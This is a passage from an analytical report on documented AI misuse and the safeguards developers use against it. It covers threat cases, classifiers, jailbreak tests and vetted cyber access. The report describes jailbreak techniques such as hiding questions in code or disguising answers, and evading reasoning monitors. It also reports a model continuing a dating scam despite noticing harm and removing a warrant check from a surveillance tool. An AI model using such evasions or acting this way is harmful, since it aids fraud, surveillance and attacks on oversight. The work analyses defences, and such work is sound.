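By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar methods among criminals and lone activists as well as states. Its most extensive case is GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group automated most stages of its work, from preparing phishing emails to sorting stolen data. It also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, alter the malware until it passed. Security companies normally slow attackers down by publishing a way to detect a tool, which forces the attackers to spend time on a new one, but automating the changes could shrink that delay to almost nothing.

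The group's main targets were Ukrainian officials and makers of drone technology. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic claims only that the group targeted more than 20, and its count includes those that appear only in plans or reconnaissance.

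The group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and Microsoft published its own report on that method in July 2026. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks happened, but it does not confirm how much of the work Claude did, which only Anthropic could see.

The five biological cases Anthropic describes all involve working scientists, whereas the threat models in developers' frameworks typically centre on a novice who wants to make a known weapon. In one case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also lead to a laboratory accident or produce knowledge that someone could use to create a dangerous strain.

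The researcher used American servers to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It does not claim that any of the five scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

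These cases suggest that a safeguard designed around novices may cover only part of the problem. In two of them, the researchers were redesigning toxins, and the biology classifier let most of the work through because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The report includes no novices, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because Anthropic selected cases in which the danger was hard to judge, and a novice who openly asks for a weapon is much easier to judge. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

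### Seven areas of harm

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Area | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Espionage, data theft for extortion, automated searches for software flaws, and a lone activist who attacked European political organisations |
| Influence operations | Nine cases, some run by states and others by commercial firms |
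| Surveillance | Tools to profile dissidents and religious minorities, and a national interception system in Mali |
| Scams and fraud | A network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps |
| Biology | Five research programmes with possible dangerous uses |
| Conventional weapons | Six cases, including a guided rocket in Yemen whose test flight appears to have failed |
| Distillation | Large-scale copying of Claude's abilities by seven Chinese laboratories |

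The number of cases in each area doesn't show how often that kind of misuse happens. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. A report could include nine influence operations and one fraud even if fraud were far more common.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It belongs on the list because a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But it also takes business from Anthropic, so the company has a stronger commercial interest in publicising it than the other six.

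### What other companies report

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can run campaigns against many victims at once, which used to take a team. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. It also doesn't know how the same attackers would have fared without AI, so it cannot measure uplift as a controlled trial would.

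OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The February 2026 update, which has the same title, likewise describes people who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different steps.

Google's account of misuse has changed faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malware that called on AI while it ran. The May 2026 edition described a transition to "industrial-scale" use. That month Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented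 that by discovering the exploit.

These descriptions can both be true. An attacker using familiar methods can do far more damage if AI lets him attack fifty companies in the time he used to need for one. The reports provide better evidence that AI increases the number of attempts than that it makes each attempt more likely to succeed or more harmful.

Google also has an advantage in observing misuse, because its tracker draws on Mandiant, its business that helps companies recover from attacks, as well as on abuse of its Gemini models. Mandiant's investigators can examine a victim's computers, so they may find evidence of attacks that used another developer's model.

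### Fraud

The only fraud case in Anthropic's September report shows how little effort it now takes to deceive many people. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages and matches.

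About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid these gig workers to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users would believe the other profiles were real too. The system worked because Claude could keep thousands of conversations going and the workers could appear on video.

Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the user thought he was talking to a real woman. The model occasionally identified the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character anyway. A developer therefore has to look at the whole business to detect a scam like this one.

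OpenAI found a comparable operation in Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), the fraudsters used ChatGPT to make promotional material for a fake dating service and to write romantic and sexual messages. They then persuaded victims to complete "missions" that required increasingly large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scheme could be defrauding hundreds of people a month. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes another scheme from the same OpenAI report, in which fraudsters posed as lawyers and officials and offered fake legal services to people who had already lost money to fraud.

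Official statistics cover far more victims but contain less detail about AI. The FBI first counted fraud that used AI separately in its report for 2025, which recorded more than 22,000 such complaints and losses of nearly $900 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

That figure is probably well below the true amount. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the dating apps' customers had no reason to suspect it. But a complaint that involves AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it. To estimate uplift, researchers would have to compare what similar scams earned with and without AI, and neither the police nor the developers have published such a comparison.

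### Sexual imagery

Anthropic's threat report has no section on sexual images, partly because Claude does not generate images. The clearest case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph.

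The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included swimwear, and it could not tell which images people had consented to, so three million is not a count of victims. But if even one in a hundred showed a real person who had not agreed to it, there would be 30,000 such images.

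X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

The misuse in this case required no skill, no jailbreak and hardly any deception. The results were public, so finding them did not take a threat intelligence team. Much of the harm came from the product's design, which put the tool beneath every photograph on a large social network. In the harm chain, that placement raises the share of willing people who try. The case also suggests that a developer can prevent a lot of this misuse with ordinary product decisions, such as making the tool refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs.

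The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Part of the increase may come from more searching or from a few prolific offenders, but video generators also improved greatly that year. The charity's analysts assess the material directly, so the count does not depend on a developer's account of what its users did.

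The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Unlike the developers' frameworks, the ban applies even when the harm is not catastrophic. It is too early to know how well regulators will enforce it. They will find it easier to act against a company such as xAI than against someone who runs an image generator on their own computer.

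### Influence operations and their reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 covers content that stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories require wider exposure, and those near the top also require effects such as a response from politicians.

| Operation | Exposed by | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
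| Posts on Kenyan politics | Anthropic | 1 | Confined to fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Iranian posts on X, 2025 | OpenAI | 1 | Typically 150 to 350 views per post and no likes |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | 2 | At least 8,913 articles, but little engagement |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 | Daily broadcasts, also carried by local news outlets |
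| Articles by fake Western journalists, from Iran | OpenAI | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Fake Latin American research centre, from Russia | OpenAI | 5 | Public comments by politicians in several countries |

AI made content cheap to produce but did not bring it an audience. The French agency's sites published in about 20 languages, and almost nobody responded. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media already had listeners. The trials in which AI out-persuaded skilled humans are consistent with this, because the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, so the AI did not have to attract them.

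The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 is the strongest evidence that these campaigns can matter. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how it recruited local people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. These recruits apparently believed they were doing honest research. It was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to OpenAI's account in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The operation's success probably owed more to its unwitting employees and to real news outlets than to AI.

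The operators' own claims are unreliable, and those who have to satisfy a funder have good reason to exaggerate. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part, and OpenAI could not confirm everything in their reports. Internal reports from the Iranian operation with the fake journalists appeared to exaggerate its results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Anthropic also had difficulty verifying the claims of a Turkish company that sold an election manipulation system for use in Malaysia. The system's dashboard showed millions of views for one official, but the company's own software had produced the figures.

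Outsiders can check influence operations better than most other misuse, because their output is public. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia. The institute had listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations as affiliates. The Council then asked them, and none had heard of the institute. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the posts got few views and that OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

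The companies also choose which operations to publicise. In June 2026 OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about accounts that probably originated in China, and found that their content had not spread meaningfully beyond the accounts themselves. Exposing covert propaganda is useful even when the propaganda fails. But OpenAI is a party to the American debate about AI, and its report does not show that opposition to the industry comes from abroad.

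### Violence and the decision to call the police

Some people who went on to commit violence had used a chatbot beforehand. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If that description is accurate, he probably would have managed without ChatGPT.

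A mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 changed the debate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its standard for a referral. It later loosened the standard and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

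This decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, angry, or frightened of their own thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would have to investigate more than a hundred people for each real threat, and some of those visits could go badly wrong. People in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to one that nobody monitors.

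That is a strong argument against automatic reporting, but it is weaker once trained staff have read the conversations. In the Canadian case, people had read them, and some were worried enough to suggest calling the police. The requirement that a risk be imminent is also poorly suited to attacks that take months to plan. The ban came eight months before the shooting, and the attacker then opened a second account.

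A better rule for reporting users to police would put more weight on how specific and credible a plan is and less on how soon it might happen. Named victims, access to weapons and practical preparation would all count. Companies should also publish how many users they report and, where police will tell them, how many of those reports proved useful. Without these figures, the public learns about a company's reporting threshold only when the company has set it too high.

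### What happens out of the developers' sight

The threat reports all have the same gap, because a developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers but not an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. In a case Anthropic reported in Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system could produce a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part of it at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the system because it ran on local models.

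Other users switch models when one refuses. The virology platform automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would reject. Infobae reports that a Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, used locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models as well as ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign but later helped polish status reports about it, which is partly how OpenAI found out that the campaign had gone ahead.

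If Anthropic or OpenAI reported fewer cases next year, that could be because its safeguards had deterred people or because the same people had moved to models that leave no record with any company. Evidence of harm to victims can help show which happened, because Mandiant can examine a hacked network, the Internet Watch Foundation can count abusive videos and the FBI can count complaints, whichever model the offender used.

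## How safeguards are chosen for each kind of misuse

A developer can act against misuse when the user signs up, when the model answers, when a separate classifier screens the exchange, or weeks later when an investigator reviews the account. At each stage, the developer has different information about the user and places different burdens on legitimate customers by intervening. Developers therefore guard against a would-be bioterrorist, a romance scammer and a hacker in different ways. Their choice of safeguards depends largely on how well they can tell from a request what the user intends to do with the answer.

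Developers could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes filtering the training data and removing particular knowledge after training, which is called "unlearning". But filtering out virology would also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a user can paste the missing material into a prompt. A modest amount of further training may also reverse unlearning. For now, developers mostly leave the abilities in place and try to control their use.

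### The layers a request passes through

The first layer of safeguards controls who may use the model. Developers check users of most models only lightly, but for the most capable models they may ask for an identity document, proof of employment or evidence of past security work. These checks stop people who cannot or will not identify themselves, but not people who pass and still mean harm, or criminals who take over a legitimate customer's account.

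The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, then use ratings from people or other AI systems to reinforce good answers. This changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove what it can do, so a user may still get the answer by rephrasing a request, dividing it into steps or placing it inside another task. Someone who can train the model further can undo the refusals with as few as several dozen harmful examples.

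OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone with 20 jailbreaks of this kind would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past Astra. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. According to the card, attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more credible.

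A separate classifier scores the request and the answer, and if the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or hands it to a weaker model. The classifier can catch a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has got past the model's training. It usually fails by missing harmful text in an unfamiliar disguise or by flagging harmless text that resembles something dangerous.

Some intentions only become clear over time, so OpenAI combines safety signals from several conversations, and Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company considers high risk. This helps against a user who divides an attack into innocent-looking pieces, unless the user also spreads the pieces across accounts or companies. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a further weakness, because a malicious user could instruct the model to evade them. OpenAI's *Safety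 overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes do this when testers instructed it to.

Bans come last, sometimes with a referral to the authorities. A banned user may already have got what he wanted before the ban, and he may open another account. Anthropic shares technical indicators that can help its partners recognise the same attacker elsewhere, as Guru and colleagues describe. Before referring a user to the police, a developer has to judge how credible the threat is, as OpenAI did when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

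### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which is based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use this list to generate many example conversations. Anthropic trained one classifier on these examples to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers as it produced them. When Anthropic's view of a threat changes, it can rewrite the constitution and generate new training data.

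The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce both figures and fix two weaknesses they had found. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across a harmless-looking computer program and tell the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer could not understand it.

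These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two suggested that someone could find a third attack that weakened the model less.

The first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the request. A riddle about "winter's breath" may look innocent on its own but not when read with the clues that define it. This classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run than a version of the earlier design. The next change added a cheaper classifier in front, which screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious part. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because it does not refuse anything.

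The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. It takes the numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the alarm, and gave most weight to the points where the probe scored harm as most likely. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings just because some conversations that begin the same way later turn harmful.

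The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The combined score works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
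| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. The fortyfold reduction reported in the abstract is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier, but even against the earlier design the saving is almost thirtyfold. The gain in false refusals is smaller than the headline figures imply. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the original paper, but when they measured a system of the earlier design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage system before it.

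To test the final system's robustness, paid red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's under the marking scheme. The red-teamers found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. That is an impressive result for the developer's own test, but one success is too few for a precise comparison with the earlier design. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

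Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government and independent testers have also attacked versions of these classifiers.

### Which safeguard for which harm

Comparing the average harm from answering a type of request with the harm from refusing it explains much of how developers match safeguards to misuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a legitimate user costs him $10 in lost time. If one in ten million requests about growing a certain pathogen comes from a capable attacker, and answering him would add $1 billion to expected harm, then answering costs $100 on average. That is more than the $10 lost by refusing, so the developer should refuse all these requests. Now suppose one in a thousand requests for a persuasive letter comes from a fraudster, who makes an extra $500 from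 it. Answering then costs only 50 cents on average, so the developer should write the letter and look for the fraudster in some other way.

Investigating scammers after the model has answered works because fraud is repetitive. A single romance scam letter gives investigators almost no evidence, but a scammer may request thousands from the same account, all written as a lonely engineer on an oil rig. Banning him after the first hundred victims still protects everyone he would have approached next. With a pathogen, detection after the answer may come too late to prevent any harm. Developers therefore concentrate classifiers that block answers on biological and chemical weapons, and rely more on investigations and bans for scams and influence operations.

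A request can also be worth blocking in advance because nobody has a good reason to make it. A sexual image of a real person who has not consented does far less harm than a pandemic, but refusing to make one hardly affects legitimate users, so the harm prevented still outweighs the burden on them.

Safeguards against hacking are harder to choose because both wrongly refusing and wrongly answering can do serious harm. Refusing may leave a hospital with an unpatched server, while answering may help someone break into it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models block activity the company prohibits outright, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and that the company directs users to a verification programme for work that both attackers and defenders do. Verification lowers the chance that an answer goes to a criminal. If one in a hundred anonymous users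 who ask for an exploit is a criminal, but only one in ten thousand verified users is, the company can sensibly give verified users an answer that it withholds from anonymous ones.

### The same request from a researcher and a criminal

Suppose a hospital uses a file-sharing program, and two people paste the same part of the program's source code into a public chatbot. Both ask whether the code that reads uploaded files has a flaw and how someone could exploit it. One works on the hospital's security team, and the other plans to encrypt the hospital's records and demand a ransom.

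Creating an account is unlikely to separate the criminal from the researcher, since both can supply an email address and a means of payment. The model's training doesn't separate them either. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of an attack. Both may therefore learn where the flaw is, but neither gets an exploit. The patch helps the criminal somewhat, because it shows him what was wrong with the original code. The refusal holds the researcher back, because a working exploit would let her prove to the hospital's managers that the repair is urgent.

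A classifier that reads only this exchange has to treat the researcher and the criminal alike, because their text is identical. However accurate it becomes, it will either block both or help both, depending on how strictly it is set.

The researcher may have spent months reviewing her employer's software, while the criminal may have asked last week for a list of hospitals with old equipment and a way to hide a program from antivirus software. A system that connects a user's conversations could mark the criminal's account as high risk and refuse him more often. But a careful criminal would make those earlier requests from another account, or to another company's model.

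Verification distinguishes the researcher from the criminal, but it takes time. Under Anthropic's programme, the researcher would need one level of access to confirm the flaw and a higher one to develop an exploit. For the higher level, the hospital would have to apply and show that it has a qualified testing team. The criminal would have to invent a plausible organisation or steal a verified user's login. But if he found a jailbreak in an afternoon, he would have an exploit before the researcher was approved.

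Anthropic can ban him afterwards and share what it knows about his tools. That may protect the next hospital.

### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic's first large experiment with vetted access began in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

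Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. This is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. Anthropic acknowledges that the main obstacle is now checking, disclosing and patching them. After reaching that count, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

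In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing such abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which no developer had yet built as far as it knew. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted users, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic had also written that safeguards must be both strong and precise, and it seems to have made the public release possible by accepting much less precision. The system sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and many of those requests were harmless.

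For security work that the public models block, users can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
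| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and, for Red Team Access, evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Customers normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

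Some of these requirements protect against the theft of an approved account. API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, must expire within a week, and Anthropic will stop accepting them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. But the organisation only has to attest that it has several other protections, including background checks and control over employees' devices. The programme therefore checks who the customer is more thoroughly than how well the customer guards its access.

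OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it expanded in August 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each option would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

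| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows differ little because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training led it to refuse almost all of these requests, even with the outer safeguards removed. To serve the specialists, OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The test measures willingness to answer, not the quality of the answer, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, perhaps because its reports were shorter.

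OpenAI was more restrictive with Astra. It released the model broadly on 3 September but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, which OpenAI declined to name. Fortune also notes that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. The company therefore profits from selling to defenders while deciding which defenders to trust, though that doesn't make the restriction insincere.

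### What refusals cost defenders and scientists

Security workers have long complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many face high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models. According to TechRound, OpenAI's restrictions slowed down good-faith work, which is why it had created an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic warns that even verified users may be blocked from work that their tier allows.

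Removing these obstacles can help considerably. The technology chief of SpecterOps, the security firm that helped AISI build its hardest range, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that older models had failed to do over weeks of intermittent attempts. OpenAI published this testimonial to promote its product, and the gain may be due as much to the model's greater skill as to its fewer refusals. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws remain unfixed because a model refused to help.

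Biologists faced a stricter limit. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. People who asked about their own laboratory results could get answers from a weaker model instead. Anthropic reasoned that developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology.

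In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. The system still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biological research and drug development. Anthropic also announced that month that biology and chemistry researchers would stay limited to its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. Life scientists can now apply through that programme for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's latest restricted model.

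False alarms concentrate on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, so a low average rate can hide a serious problem for them. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but even a much lower rate could disrupt one group's work. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their classifier. If one request in a thousand came from a biologist and all the refusals fell on biologists, half of their requests would fail. The real concentration is surely less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Developers should publish refusal rates by profession or subject, because a rate for all traffic reveals little about the users most affected.

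Vetted access reduces these problems for some people and creates new ones for others. A large bank can produce audit certificates and a list of qualified testers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may qualify for Defense Access, but cannot get Red Team Access as an individual. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Governments share that power. In 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Such controls could therefore cut off a foreign hospital that had done nothing wrong.

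### Defences in the model or downstream

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think developers and governments expect too much of the model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model has no access to. Their main example is phishing. A marketing department and a thief may use the same persuasive email, so the text a model is asked to write does not show which of them will send it. The danger often lies in a link or attachment the thief adds later.

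Refusing to write any email that could be used for phishing would make a model useless to honest customers, but writing them would help thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where attacks reach their targets. An email provider can see the suspicious link, the sender's address and the million identical messages. Its filter also works on phishing emails that people wrote themselves or produced with an unprotected model.

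Anthropic accepts much of the premise, writing in its explanation of the biology safeguards that beneficial and harmful research often look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. But Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, that if a classifier can't tell harmful research from beneficial and a mistake could be catastrophic, it should block both, and scientists should be able to identify themselves through another route.

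Account histories and identity checks can also give developers some of the context that a single request lacks, though imperfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against safeguards that rely on only one exchange. It is weaker when the company also knows that the user works for a hospital, for example, or when the harm is plain from the request itself, as when someone asks a model to undress a person in a photograph.

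The case for building safeguards into the model also depends on how good the downstream defences are. Email filters are cheap, and their operators can update them every day. The downstream defences against a new pathogen include checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines, some of which would start working only after people had fallen ill. It therefore makes sense for a developer to accept many false refusals in biology but leave most phishing defence to email providers and banks.

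Cybersecurity lies between the two, and there the two kinds of defence depend on each other. Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Open-weight models also follow the leaders. If that forecast is right, restrictions on today's best model mainly delay misuse, and the delay helps little unless defenders use it to repair their software. OpenAI argues similarly in its August announcement on Astra that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

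An invented example shows why it makes sense to invest in both model safeguards and downstream defences. Suppose 1,000 criminals plan attacks, and half of them use a protected model whose safeguards stop 80% of them. The other 500 use a model without safeguards, so 600 attacks go ahead in total. Improving the protected model's safeguards until they stop 90% would only reduce the total to 550. A downstream defence that stopped 80% of the original 600 would leave 120, because it works whichever model the attacker used. If no model had safeguards, the same defence would leave 200.

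The Frontier Model Forum counts support for outside defences among developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, for example, announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help the maintainers of open-source software. The credits will fund repairing known flaws, automating the search for others and redesigning projects to resist whole classes of attack. They can pay for Claude to find a flaw and draft a patch, but a volunteer still has to check the patch, and every hospital that runs the software still has to install it.

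## What tests of the safeguards have found

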